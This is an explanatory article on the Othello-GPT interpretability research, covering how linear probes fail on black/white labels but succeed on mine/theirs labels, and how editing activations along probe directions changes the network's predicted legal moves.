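# Othello-GPT's linear board representation, and whether linear world-model findings carried over to larger models

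## What is Othello-GPT, and what is a linear world model?

Othello-GPT is a small neural network that predicts moves in the board game Othello. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained it only on lists of moves and then searched its internal activity for a record of the board. They were responding to a dispute about how some language models, which learn by predicting the next word of a text, can solve logic puzzles and write basic code. One explanation is that the models have memorised "surface statistics", a very long list of correlations between words. Another is that they hold a *world model*, an internal representation of the state of the process that produced the text, and use it to make predictions. Othello makes this easier to test because the state is the position on the board, which anyone can check, whereas it is hard even to say what the state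 would be for ordinary prose.

Li and colleagues found a record of the board, but they needed a fairly complex probe to recover it. A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that simple weighted sums recover it almost perfectly if each disc is labelled "mine" or "theirs", from the perspective of the player about to move, rather than "black" or "white". That result made a toy network a standard example for a general claim about how neural networks store information. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, list Othello-GPT in the same table of evidence for the claim as language models with up to 70 billion parameters.

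### The game

Othello is a two-player game on an 8×8 board, with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Columns are lettered from left to right and rows are numbered from top to bottom. The game starts with black discs on d5 and e4 and white discs on d4 and e5, and Black moves first. A legal move places a disc on an empty square so that one or more enemy discs lie in an unbroken horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between it and another disc of the mover's colour. All the enemy discs caught this way flip to the mover's colour. The World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello* make flipping compulsory, and a player who cannot flip any discs forfeits the turn.

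Rose (2005), in *Othello*, illustrates the rules with this opening:

| Move | Player | Square | Discs that flip | Colour of e5 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black | f5 | e5 | black |
| 2 | White | f6 | e5 | white |
| 3 | Black | e6 | e5 | black |
| 4 | White | f4 | e4 and f5 | black |
| 5 | Black | e3 | e4 | black |
| 6 | White | c5 | d5 and e5 | white |

The disc on e5 changes colour four times in six moves, although e5 never appears in the list of moves. Its colour depends on the geometry of the board and the order of play.

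A move can also flip discs far from where it is played. In another of Rose's positions, Black has a disc on f1, White holds f2 to f7, and Black plays f8. All six white discs flip, including the one on f2, at the far end of the column. A white disc on e6 stays white, even though black discs surround it after the move, because it does not lie on a line between f8 and another black disc. The written record of the move is just "f8", so a reader can't tell which discs it flipped without knowing where the other discs stood.

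### The network and what it learned

The idea of using a game in this way came from earlier work on chess. In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on chess games written only as lists of moves. To test a network, they gave it a partial game and the starting square of a piece, such as a bishop, and checked whether the next square it predicted was one that piece could reach. Networks trained on 200,000 games predicted legal moves with high accuracy. Toshniwal and colleagues did not examine how the networks did this, and Li and colleagues took up that question. They chose Othello because its rules are simpler than those of chess, but its tree of possible games is still far too large to memorise.

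Othello-GPT has a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc (the four centre squares are full from the start). A token doesn't specify the disc's colour or the square's coordinates. Each token enters the network as a vector that is random before training, so neighbouring squares are at first as unrelated as opposite corners. The network has eight layers, eight attention heads per layer, and 512-dimensional vectors. That implies about 25 million parameters, since a standard transformer layer of this width has roughly 12 × 512² weights, or 3.1 million. After each move, the network assigns a probability to each of the 60 possible next moves, and training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the move that came next in the game record.

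Li and colleagues trained separate versions of Othello-GPT on two kinds of data. For the "championship" version, they combined 7,605 games from one website with 132,921 from another and used four fifths of them for training. The "synthetic" version was trained on 20 million games made of random legal moves. Random games make the experiment cleaner because strategy doesn't help predict a random move, so the best a network can do is work out which moves are legal and assign its probability to those. "Othello-GPT" alone usually means the synthetic version, which is the one Nanda and colleagues studied.

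Li and colleagues tested the network on games it had not seen in training, checking whether its most probable next move at each step was legal. The synthetic version chose an illegal move 0.01% of the time, the championship version 5.17%, and the same network with untrained, random weights 93.29%. The gap between the two trained versions is hard to interpret, because the championship version had about 180 times fewer training games and also had to learn from players who were trying to win. The test is also lenient, because it requires one legal move rather than the whole set and, as Nanda and colleagues point out, it is more likely late in a game that every empty square is legal. Still, an error rate of 0.01% across whole games needs an explanation.

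Li and colleagues tested whether the network had simply memorized games. Black has four possible first moves, and they built a new training set of 20 million games that left out one of them, and with it a quarter of the game tree. A network trained on this set had never seen a sequence beginning with the missing move, yet its error rate was only 0.02%, so it cannot have been looking up stored games. However, some of the test positions may still have come up in training, because, as Li and colleagues note, different sequences can lead to the same position. The network could also have passed the test without representing the board, by learning a large set of rules of thumb that hold in all four quarters of the tree. Telling these possibilities apart requires examining the network's internals.

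### Where to look, and with what

At each position in the sequence a transformer holds a vector, which in Othello-GPT is a list of 512 numbers. It starts out as the vector for the move at that position. Every layer then adds to it twice. First the attention heads bring in information from earlier positions, and then a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes the vector where it stands. Nanda and colleagues write the two steps in a form that simplifies to this:

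x_mid = x + Head₁(x) + … + Head₈(x)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Researchers call this running total the *residual stream*. After the last layer, a matrix converts it into 60 scores, one for each move. Information flows only forwards along the sequence, so the vector at the twentieth move depends only on the first twenty moves. If the network stores a record of the board after twenty moves, that vector is the natural place for it.

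Nobody can read a board from 512 numbers by inspection, so researchers usually train a *probe*, a small classifier or regression that predicts a chosen property from a network's activations. The network itself stays frozen. For Othello, they run the network over many games, save the vectors, replay each game with an ordinary program to get the true board, and train the probe to predict that board from the vectors. Li and colleagues trained their probes to label each square black, white or empty and scored them on the fifth of the data they had held back.

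For each of the three labels, a *linear probe* multiplies the 512 numbers by a fixed set of weights and adds up the results. It then picks the label with the highest total. This can be written as softmax(Wx), where W is the table of weights and softmax turns the three totals into probabilities. Each label thus corresponds to a direction in the 512-dimensional space, and the probe measures how far the vector extends along it. A *nonlinear probe* adds a hidden layer, giving softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂x)), where ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The hidden layer lets the probe compute conditions such as "one or the other but not both", which no single weighted sum can express.

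A powerful probe may compute the board itself instead of reading it from the network. Suppose that the residual stream contained only a list of the moves so far. A large enough probe could learn the rules of Othello from its own training data, replay the game from the list, and report the board correctly. Its accuracy would then not show that the network represents the board. This is a practical concern because Li and colleagues found that the accuracy of their nonlinear probes rose as they added hidden units. The bigger probes may have extracted more of the information present, or they may have computed more of the board themselves. The standard precaution is to restrict the probe to weighted sums. Lee and colleagues cite the example of a 2019 study of grammar by Hewitt and Manning, who used a linear probe to keep it from learning to parse sentences on its own.

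Even with this precaution, some successes of a linear probe are uninteresting. For example, whether a square is occupied is already a linear function of the input, because it only depends on whether the token for that square has appeared. The colour of the disc is harder to read from the input because it depends on all the flips.

A second safeguard is to run the same probe on an untrained network. Guessing "empty" every time is wrong for 47% of squares, but linear probes on a network with random weights were wrong for only 27 to 29%, because random weights preserve some trace of the moves. Probes on a trained network therefore have to beat the 27 to 29% error rate rather than the 47%. Li and colleagues also found that nonlinear probes did hardly any better than linear ones on the untrained network, which is good evidence that their probes were not replaying whole games from raw traces of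 the moves. It is still possible that the trained network computes most of the board state and a nonlinear probe computes the rest.

### World models and linear representations

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but to have a world model, the network must also use it. The term has no agreed definition. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) and *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) both try to define it. The second paper is by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, all of whom worked on the original Othello paper. They describe a robot vacuum cleaner whose network receives camera images and sends commands to the motors. The network uses a world model if one can split its computation into two stages, the first from the image to the robot's state on a floor plan and the second from that state to the commands. They add conditions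 to rule out an intermediate state that is a trivial consequence of the data or the task. For Othello-GPT, the two stages would run from the moves to the board and from the board to the legal moves. Probes give evidence about the first stage. To test the second, researchers have to change the internal board during a run and see whether the predictions change to match.

"Linear" describes how the network stores such a state. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls a representation linear if its *features*, the properties of the input that it encodes, correspond to directions in the space of activations. If features f₁ and f₂ are present with strengths a₁ and a₂, the activation vector is a₁W₁ + a₂W₂, where W₁ and W₂ are their directions. In word vectors, for example, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen".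 A feature can be a complicated function of the input and still be represented linearly. Who owns the disc on a given square after thirty moves depends on those moves in a complicated way, but the definition only requires that the network store the result along a fixed direction.

The *linear representation hypothesis* is the claim that neural networks generally store features in this way. The literature is imprecise about how generally. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version, on which all features are linear, from a weak one, on which some are. The strong version has counterexamples, while the weak one is nearly unfalsifiable because finding a nonlinear feature doesn't contradict it. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a family of claims. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) separates two of them, that a network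 stores features linearly and that a linear operation can recover them. It also proves that linear and nonlinear decoding differ in how much they can achieve.

Lee and colleagues propose replacing general arguments about the hypothesis with narrower claims. Each claim should specify a model, a location in that model, a feature, a dataset and a tolerated error, and whether it is about the representation being present or being used. This seems right, and Othello-GPT shows why the feature must be specified. Elhage and colleagues noted in 2022 that whether a representation counts as linear depends on which features you choose. Othello-GPT's board representation fails the linearity test at every layer when the features are "black" and "white", but passes from the middle layers on when they are "mine" and "theirs".

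A linear format helps researchers reverse-engineer a network, that is, work out the procedure that training has produced. The residual stream is a sum of contributions from every earlier component, so a linear probe's score can be split exactly into those contributions. If a probe gives a certain score to "the disc on f2 is theirs", a researcher can calculate how much of it came from the original move vector, each attention head and each MLP. A nonlinear probe's score can't be split this way. A linear format also suits the network's own computation, because heads and MLPs begin by taking weighted sums of the residual stream, so a later layer can use a linear feature without decoding it first. Elhage and colleagues infer from this that linear representations are the natural format for neural networks. Their intuition is that nonlinear ones, though possible, are generally inefficient. The report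 of a board that only nonlinear probes could read was therefore a puzzling exception.

### From 25 million parameters to billions

The largest Llama-2 model, with 70 billion parameters, is about 2,800 times the size of Othello-GPT, but other differences may matter more. Othello-GPT learned from games in which every move is legal, and the state of a 64-square board fully determines which moves may come next. A language model learns from text about countless situations, some of them fictional or misreported, and nobody has a complete list of the variables it would need to track. It probably also has to store far more features than its vectors have dimensions, whereas the 192 features of an Othello board (three possible states for each of 64 squares) fit easily into Othello-GPT's 512 dimensions.

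Li and colleagues hoped that their methods would prove useful for natural language, but left open whether similar representations would turn up there. Elhage and colleagues, writing about their own toy networks, called it "very unclear" what to generalise from them to real ones. Four years later, Lee and colleagues are just as wary. They caution that support for linear representations in one model does not guarantee them in another with different data or a different architecture, and that new models keep replacing the ones researchers have studied. Othello-GPT has 25 million parameters, and the work on it could be relevant to models thousands of times larger in two ways. Larger models might also hold board-like states and store them linearly. Or the finding might be peculiar to Othello, but researchers might still use its lesson about method, that when a linear probe fails, they may have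 picked the wrong labels.

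## Why did linear probes fail on black and white but work on mine and theirs?

Li and colleagues trained separate black/white/empty probes after each of the eight layers. The table shows the percentage of squares the probes misclassified, both for the Othello-GPT trained on synthetic games and for the same network with random weights.

| After layer | Linear probe, random weights | Linear probe, trained network | Nonlinear probe, random weights | Nonlinear probe, trained network |
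|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.7 | 21.9 | 25.5 | 11.3 |
| 2 | 27.1 | 20.5 | 25.4 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 27.6 | 20.4 | 25.5 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 28.0 | 20.6 | 25.8 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 28.3 | 21.1 | 26.0 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 28.5 | 21.6 | 26.2 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 28.7 | 22.2 | 26.2 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 28.9 | 23.1 | 26.4 | 4.6 |

The linear probes' error rate never fell below 20%, and training the network had lowered it by only 5 to 7 points. Nonlinear probes given the same vectors reached an error rate of 1.7% after the seventh layer, although their hidden layer barely helped on the random network. The gap was smaller in the championship version, where the error rate was about 24% for linear probes and 9.4% at best for nonlinear ones.

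Li and colleagues concluded that the representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way". They also had reason to trust the nonlinear probes because using them to edit the activations changed the network's predicted moves to suit the edited board.

### A neuron that swapped colours every move

Nanda's *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* (2023) considered two explanations for these numbers. The network might really use a nonlinear format, which its later layers could work with directly. Or it might store some simpler features linearly, which the probe's hidden layer combined into black and white. He leaned towards the second, but counted the successful edits as moderate evidence for the first.

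Two other researchers had already disagreed about this question. Chris Olah, a co-author of Elhage and colleagues' paper on superposition, predicted that the probe was doing its own computation on top of a linear representation. Martin Wattenberg, a co-author of the original Othello paper, thought the representation was nonlinear. Nanda heard about this discussion only after his own experiments and reports it second-hand, so it does not count as a formal forecast, but it shows that people who knew the subject well were unsure of the answer or disagreed about it.

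Nanda found the answer while studying how the network scored a single move. He took the first 30 moves of a game and replaced the last one, so that a square he calls C0 changed from a legal next move to an illegal one. (His numbering starts at zero.) He then ran the network on the altered game while copying in the activations of single neurons from the original run, to see which would restore the score for C0. Neuron 1393 in layer 5 restored about 75% of it on its own.

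To find out what made this neuron fire, he looked at the 30 moves, out of about 3,000, on which it was most active. Within a game it fired on alternate moves, which were odd in some games and even in others. Some of the positions had a black disc on D1 and a white disc on E2, and others had the reverse. In all of them, the disc on D1 belonged to the opponent and the disc on E2 to the player about to move. C0, D1 and E2 lie next to each other on a diagonal, so this arrangement makes C0 a legal move if C0 is empty. This description is incomplete, because the neuron stayed inactive in a fair number of positions that fit it.

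Nanda's notes from that point suggest that linear probes fail because the game is turn-based and "internal repns don't actually care about white or black". He tested this by training one linear probe only on positions with Black to move and another only on positions with White to move. Both probes labelled the discs black or white, and both were nearly perfect on their own half of the data. The direction that separated black from white in one probe was close to the negative of the direction in the other. Each probe also worked fairly well on the other's positions if its two colours were swapped, though less well in the corners.

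Nanda's test was somewhat easier than Li and colleagues' because he left out the first and last five moves of every game. He first thought of the labels as "next player" and "previous player", and Olah suggested "mine" and "theirs" as a cleaner alternative. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) calls the same labelling an "egocentric" view of the board.

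### Why one probe for all moves cancels itself out

Some algebra shows why the original linear probes had to fail. For one occupied square, let c be +1 if its disc is black and −1 if it is white. Let t be +1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. Suppose the network stores the product m = c × t, which is +1 when the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 when it belongs to the opponent.

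| Disc | Player to move | c | t | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| black | Black | +1 | +1 | +1 (mine) |
| black | White | +1 | −1 | −1 (theirs) |
| white | Black | −1 | +1 | −1 (theirs) |
| white | White | −1 | −1 | +1 (mine) |

If t is fixed, the colour is easy to read, because c = m when Black is to move and c = −m when White is to move. That is why Nanda's two half-data probes both worked and pointed in opposite directions.

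Now train a single linear probe on all four cases. Give it both m and t, since the turn is almost always clear from whether the number of moves so far is odd or even. The probe computes a score

s = a·m + b·t + d

and answers "black" if s is positive and "white" if it is negative. Its answer is right when c·s, the *margin*, is positive. In the order of the table, the four margins are

a + b + d

−a − b + d

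a − b − d

−a + b − d

and they add up to zero whatever a, b and d are. Two things follow. First, the four margins can't all be positive, so no linear rule gets all four cases right. Three is possible: the rule s = m + t − 1 is wrong only about a black disc with White to move.

Second, training will not find even the rule that gets three cases right. Probe training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for a single case is log(1 + e^(−margin)). This function curves upwards, so when the four cases are equally common, the average loss can't be lower than the loss at the average margin. The average margin is zero, so the minimum loss is log 2, or about 0.69, and the probe reaches it only when all four margins are zero, which requires a = b = d = 0. The rule that gets three cases right has a higher loss, about 1.0, because it is confident in the case it gets wrong. The best linear probe for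 colour therefore has zero weights and gives black and white a probability of one half each.

A probe with a hidden layer can tell black from white. Let the score for black be |m + t| and the score for white be |m − t|. When m and t are equal, the disc is black and the scores are 2 and 0. When they differ, it is white and the scores are 0 and 2. An absolute value is the sum of two ReLU units, |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z), so four hidden units per square are enough. Nanda guessed that the nonlinear probes had learned something like this. If so, they were reading two linear features and multiplying them, as Olah had predicted.

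The algebra also implies a rough score for a linear black/white probe on the whole board. The probe can still tell which squares are empty, because that doesn't depend on whose turn it is. A game starts with 60 empty squares and loses one per move, so on average about 30 of the 64 squares, or 47%, are empty. (A footnote in Li and colleagues says that always guessing "empty" is wrong 47% of the time, but their main text implies 53%, which fits this count.) A probe that gets every empty square right and guesses black or white at random for the other 53% would score about 73.5%. Linear probes scored 71 to 73% on Li and colleagues' random network and 77 to 80% on their trained network, so the trained network gave them little more than the positions of the empty squares. Real games can push the score above 73.5%, since the four cases are not equally common on every square at every stage.

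### The corrected probes

Nanda and colleagues then repeated the test properly, with a single linear probe for all moves and the labels switched every turn. They trained on 3.5 million games, although about 100,000 samples turned out to be enough, and tested on 1,000 others. These are their accuracies in percent, with the layers numbered as they number them:

| Layer | Linear, black/white/empty | Nonlinear, black/white/empty | Linear, mine/theirs/empty |
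|---|---|---|---|
| x⁰ | 62.2 | 63.4 | 90.9 |
| x¹ | 74.8 | 88.6 | 94.8 |
| x² | 74.9 | 93.3 | 97.2 |
| x³ | 75.0 | 96.3 | 98.3 |
| x⁴ | 75.0 | 97.5 | 99.0 |
| x⁵ | 74.9 | 98.3 | 99.4 |
| x⁶ | 74.8 | 98.7 | 99.6 |
| x⁷ | 74.4 | 98.3 | 99.5 |

Changing the labels from black and white to mine and theirs cut the linear probe's error from about 25% to 0.4%. The nonlinear probe's best error was 1.3%, even though it is the more powerful probe. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own eight-layer network and got almost the same results, with accuracy of 75 to 76% for black and white and 90.8% rising to 99.5% for mine and theirs.

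The papers number the layers differently. Li and colleagues and Hazineh and colleagues count from 1, and by "layer 1" they mean the residual stream after the first layer. Nanda and colleagues count from 0 and define x⁰ as the vector before any layer has acted on it, but that definition can't be right for their mine/theirs figures, which list 90.9% accuracy at x⁰. The vector at that point contains only the latest move and its place in the sequence. Elsewhere in the same paper, their probe can only tell empty from occupied squares 76.8% of the time there, so it could hardly get all three labels right 90.9% of the time. The mine/theirs figures also match Hazineh and colleagues' layers 1 to 8 almost exactly, while the nonlinear figures line up with Li and colleagues' results only if x¹ means "after layer 1". Most likely the mine/theirs figures are shifted by one layer, and the 90.9% probably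 describes the vector after the first layer. The conclusion still holds.

The papers also differ on how well linear probes did on black and white. Li and colleagues' probes scored 77 to 80%, against about 75% in the later papers. None of the papers explains the gap. One possible cause is that Li and colleagues divided single positions at random between training and testing, so positions from the same game could end up in both, whereas Nanda and colleagues tested on separate games. Nanda and colleagues also report a baseline of 34 to 37% for a random network, about half of what Li and colleagues found. That is lower than a probe would score by always answering "empty", so it is probably not a useful baseline. Neither discrepancy comes close to explaining a jump from 75% to over 99%.

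Nanda and colleagues also trained a linear probe to detect which discs the latest move had flipped. Its F1 score rose from 75 at x⁰ to 97 at x⁵. F1 combines false alarms and misses, and suits rare events better than accuracy does. Like "mine" and "theirs", "flipped" means the same thing whichever side is moving.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) looked for a second copy of the board. A linear probe trained on 50,000 games predicted the board from the residual stream after layer 5 with 99.4% accuracy. The researchers then removed the probe's directions from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe was 33% accurate, the same as random guessing among three labels. So the network seems to keep only one linear record of the board at that layer.

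### What an accuracy of 75% is worth

The coin-toss estimate suggests that 75 per cent accuracy does not mean the network has a rough black/white board that the mine/theirs labels merely sharpen. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) tested this directly.

Garg argues that a probe's score means little without two reference points. The *floor* is the score that a predictor can reach from simple facts about the input, without access to the network's activations. The *ceiling* is the best score that the full input allows. The gap between them is the *headroom*, and the share of it that a probe recovers is

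(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

In Othello the ceiling is exactly 100%, because the moves determine the board. For the floor, Garg gave ordinary classifiers three increasingly rich summaries of the game, none of which works out any flips:

- The first summary contained only the square and the number of the move, and gave an accuracy of 62% for black, white and empty. Nanda and colleagues had a similar baseline, always choosing the most common state of each square at each point in the game, and it scored 61.8%.
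- Adding whether one of the last four moves was on the square, who made it, and how far the square is from the latest move raised this to 66%.
- Adding whether anyone had ever played on the square, which player, and how long ago raised it to 80%. This amounts to the board as it would look if no disc ever flipped.

Garg's linear black/white probe scored 74.5%, which is below the last of these floors. By the formula, it recovered −30% of the headroom. The floor came from a more flexible classifier than the probe, but using only linear classifiers still gave a floor of 76%. Garg also trained a linear probe on the placement facts and the activations together. Adding the activations lowered its accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, so a linear black/white probe that already has information about who placed each disc gains nothing from Othello-GPT's activations.

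With the labels mine, theirs and empty, the linear probe scored 98.6%. The placement facts alone gave a floor of 81%, so adding the activations raised accuracy by 18 points and recovered 92% of the headroom. The floor for black and white was almost the same, which rules out the explanation that the whole result comes from "mine" and "theirs" being easier to predict. The relabelled probe picks up the effect of the flips, which only the network's activations supplied.

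On the same scale, Hazineh and colleagues' figure of 90.8% after one layer is about halfway between Garg's floor of 81% and the ceiling. This suggests that a single layer does about half of the computation that flips require, though the comparison is only approximate because it mixes two networks and two sets of probes.

A summary that estimated flips by a rule of thumb would set a higher floor than Garg's, and every probe would then recover less of the headroom. The probes also had only about 4,700 positions per square to learn from, far fewer than in the earlier papers. This hurt the nonlinear black/white probe most. It reached 89%, or 45% of the headroom, compared with 98.7% for Nanda and colleagues' probe. The linear mine/theirs probe lost only about a point, presumably because a weighted sum takes less data to learn than a product.

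### Which features are natural?

In hindsight, "mine" and "theirs" seem the obvious labels. Hazineh and colleagues note that the network has to predict moves for both players, and that a move's legality depends only on which discs belong to the mover and which to the opponent. If every disc changed colour and the turn passed to the other player, the legal moves would stay the same. Later work on chess models uses the same relative labels, and Nanda mentions a similar observation by Haoxing Du about networks that play Go.

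The relative format also needs fewer neurons. A neuron that reads mine/theirs directions can detect "C0 is empty, D1 is theirs and E2 is mine" with one weighted sum and a threshold. If the directions stood for black and white, the network would need one such neuron for Black's turns and another for White's. It could in principle store both formats, but adding black/white would take up another direction for each square, and Nanda estimates that the existing record already uses 128 of the 512 dimensions, two per square.

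Nanda and colleagues take the episode as a warning against "projecting our preconceptions". People think of the discs as black and white because that is what they see on the board. The network never sees a board. But Nanda and colleagues go further and question whether "linear" has a fixed meaning at all, with an example that Wattenberg contributed. Imagine a network that models the physical world and computes the gravitational force between two objects,

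F = G·M₁·M₂ / r²

where r is the distance between them. Suppose that one neuron's activation equals r². A linear probe for distance will be off, because distance is the square root of the activation, so a researcher might report a nonlinear representation of distance. A linear probe for squared distance will be perfect. Since r² is what appears in the formula, it may well be the more natural quantity for this network to store. Nanda and colleagues conclude that what counts as a natural feature "may be in the eye of the beholder".

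If researchers may redefine a feature until a linear probe works, the claim that networks store features linearly can never be disproved. The Othello result is less open to this objection because the relabeling left little room to fit the data. Changing from black/white to mine/theirs only flips the sign of the labels on every other move, in the same way for all 64 squares, and the rules of the game give an independent reason for the flip. The mine/theirs labels are also no easier to predict from the placement of the discs.

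The gravity example is harder because r and r² contain the same information, so a probe score alone can't show which one the network represents. The way the rest of the network uses them can. If later layers use r² directly, then r² is the feature that matters for understanding how the network computes. In Othello-GPT, neuron 1393 responds to the board in terms of mine and theirs, and edits along the mine/theirs directions change the predicted moves as expected. These results are better evidence than any probe accuracy that the labels are natural.

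Even the feature "f5 is mine" may be built from simpler ones. A set of linear probes treats "f5 is mine" and "f6 is mine" as unrelated directions, although they share a colour and the squares are neighbours. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* found that the directions share parts, which it describes with one set of vectors for the squares, another for the three possible states, and a matrix that binds a square to a state. The original linear probes can be rebuilt from these parts, and the board is still linearly readable on this account.

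## Does Othello-GPT use the linear board when it picks a move?

A linear probe reads the board from Othello-GPT's residual stream with over 99% accuracy, but the network may not use that board to choose its moves. Suppose one part of the residual stream recorded who owns each disc, another part recorded which moves are legal, and the last layers read only the second part. A probe trained on the first part would score perfectly, yet erasing that part would not change any prediction. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg discuss a case of this kind and think it could easily arise in practice. When a vector has hundreds of dimensions, some weighted sum of them will probably match some simple fact about the world, whether or not the network uses that sum. Nanda raises a related worry, that a probe may be reading a by-product of some more useful computation.

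To test whether Othello-GPT uses the linear board, researchers run it on an unfinished game and edit the residual stream partway through the network, without changing the input moves, until the probe's output changes for one square. For example, a disc on e6 that belonged to the player about to move might now be classified as the opponent's. If the later layers use the linear board to work out the legal moves, the predictions should change to match the edited board. Otherwise, they should stay the same or become erratic.

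### How the edits are scored

Li and colleagues devised the score that most later papers use. For an edited board with N legal moves, they compare those moves with the N moves to which the edited network gives the highest probability. An illegal move among the top N is a false positive, a legal move missing from the top N is a false negative, and the error count is the sum of the two. For example, if eight moves are legal after the edit and the network's top eight include only seven of them, the error count is 2, because the top eight include one illegal move and omit one legal move.

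The two lists are always equally long, so every false positive comes with a false negative, and each wrong move adds two to the error count. An average of 0.10 over 1,000 cases therefore means 50 wrong moves in total, and at least 950 cases with no error.

The baseline is the unedited network's score against the legal moves on the edited board. It is only about 2.7 in the main experiments because the edits are small. In Li and colleagues' test cases, changing one disc altered the legality of only 2.12 squares on average. The baseline is higher than 2.12 because one changed square can cause two errors. If the edit adds an eighth legal move to the existing seven, the unedited network's top eight moves will probably include an illegal move and omit the new legal one.

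### Gradient descent through a nonlinear probe

Li and colleagues made the first edits in 2022, when only nonlinear probes seemed able to read the board. Their procedure was as follows:

1. Run the network on an unfinished game up to a chosen starting layer, and take the vector at the latest move.
2. Apply the probe to this vector and compute the cross-entropy loss between its answer and a target board, which differs from the true board on one square.
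3. Calculate how the loss changes with each of the 512 numbers in the vector, and move the vector a small step in the direction that lowers it: x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x, where L is the loss and α the step size. Repeat this several times.
4. Run the next layer on the edited vector, edit the result in the same way, and continue to the last layer.

This method uses the same loss as probe training, but it changes the vector instead of the probe's weights.

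The edit has to be repeated at later layers because the vectors at earlier moves still carry information about the true board, and attention heads keep bringing that information into the edited vector. In one example, Li and colleagues changed the model's representation of the disc on c4 after the fifth layer, and the sixth layer changed it back. They edited it again, and after a few rounds the change persisted through the later layers.

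Editing worked best when it started at the fourth layer and covered five layers in all. Starting earlier meant editing vectors that did not yet represent the board reliably. Edits that started near the end changed the probe's output, but left too little computation for the model to update its predictions to match the new board.

Li and colleagues tested 1,000 edits leading to boards that could arise in a legal game and 1,000 leading to boards that could not. The average error fell from 2.68 to 0.12 on the reachable boards and from 2.59 to 0.06 on the unreachable ones. The unreachable boards are the harder test because they could not have appeared in the training data, so the network cannot have memorised moves for them. Its later layers must be applying something more general to the recorded board.

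Li and colleagues also used the edits to find which squares each prediction depended on. They changed the squares one at a time and recorded how far the probability of the network's top move fell. In the version trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost exactly those that made the move legal. In the championship version, many other squares mattered too, which makes sense because it learned from the choices of strong players.

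The network's choices also matched some finer details of the rules. If a move would flip several discs in a line, only the nearest one affected the network's choice. This is correct because when two enemy discs stand between the new disc and a friendly one, giving the farther disc to the mover still leaves one enemy disc to capture. If a move captured discs along two lines, changing one line didn't make the network drop the move, because it was still legal along the other. A network that had only associated particular discs with particular moves probably wouldn't get both of these right.

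Nanda found these results strong but distrusted the method, because gradient descent can adjust all 512 numbers at once and may push the network into a state far from any it normally reaches. With hindsight, the successful edits also fit a linear representation. If the nonlinear probe was combining ownership with whose turn it is, the obvious way to make it read a black disc as white is to change the disc's owner, because the turn is fixed within any one position. Gradient descent may therefore have pushed the vector roughly along the mine/theirs direction, though it could also have changed the turn feature or something unrelated.

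### Moving along a single direction

If the board is stored linearly, a much simpler edit should work. For each square, Nanda took the direction in his probe that separated "mine" from "theirs", scaled to length 1. Call it u. The vector's coordinate along it is c = x·u, and he replaced c by −s·c, leaving everything else in the vector unchanged:

x′ = x − (1 + s)·c·u

With s = 1, this reverses the sign of the coordinate, so "mine" becomes "theirs" by the same amount. He made this change only once, after layer 4 (the fifth layer, since he counts from zero). It worked on the first attempt with s = 1.

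Nanda calls this the weakest part of his investigation. He had no benchmark, only a handful of case studies that he says he did not cherry-pick. The results depended a fair amount on the scale s, which he varied from 0 to 16. One edit failed after layer 4 but succeeded after layer 3. When he flipped the discs on F5 and F6 together to make G6 illegal, the effect was weaker and more fragile. Scaling the existing coordinate is also crude, because a coordinate that starts near zero stays near zero. Nanda suspected that setting it to a fixed value would work better.

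Moves that became legal through an edit also tended to get less probability than the other legal moves. In the games Nanda examined, the log-probability was about −2 for a legal move and −11 for an illegal one, or probabilities of 13.5% and 0.002%. He argues that even a rise from −11 to −4 would be a major effect. It would multiply the move's probability by about 1,100, to 1.8%, but that is still only a seventh of an ordinary legal move's probability. The error count would not register this shortfall, because it depends only on whether the move ranks above the illegal ones. An edited network with a low error count therefore has the right set of legal moves, but may still give them unequal probabilities.

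Nanda and colleagues then ran the systematic test. They added a multiple of the probe's direction to the residual stream at every layer,

x′ = x + α·p

where p is the direction for "mine", "theirs" or "empty" on the chosen square and α sets the strength. Adding the "empty" direction should erase a disc, which Li and colleagues had not tried. These are the average error counts over 1,000 cases:

| Edit | No edit | Gradient descent, nonlinear probe | Vector addition, linear probe |
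|---|---|---|---|
| Flipping a disc | 2.723 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erasing a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

For flipping, the linear edit, which adds one fixed vector per square, works about as well as the nonlinear edit, which optimises over the whole residual stream. They differ by ten wrong moves in 1,000 cases. Nanda and colleagues also ran 1,000 cases from the second half of the game, after move 30, and the error fell from 1.988 to 0.112.

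When every layer is edited, the last few edits may act directly on the output. The network computes its 60 scores as weighted sums of its final vector, so anything added just before that step changes the scores without any further computation about the board. This could contribute to the very low error for erasing, since Nanda expects the direction for "A4 is empty" to overlap with the one that raises the score of playing A4. This direct effect can't explain the results for flipping, because a vector added at the very end shifts the scores in nearly the same way in every position, while the moves that become legal when a disc is flipped depend on the discs around it.

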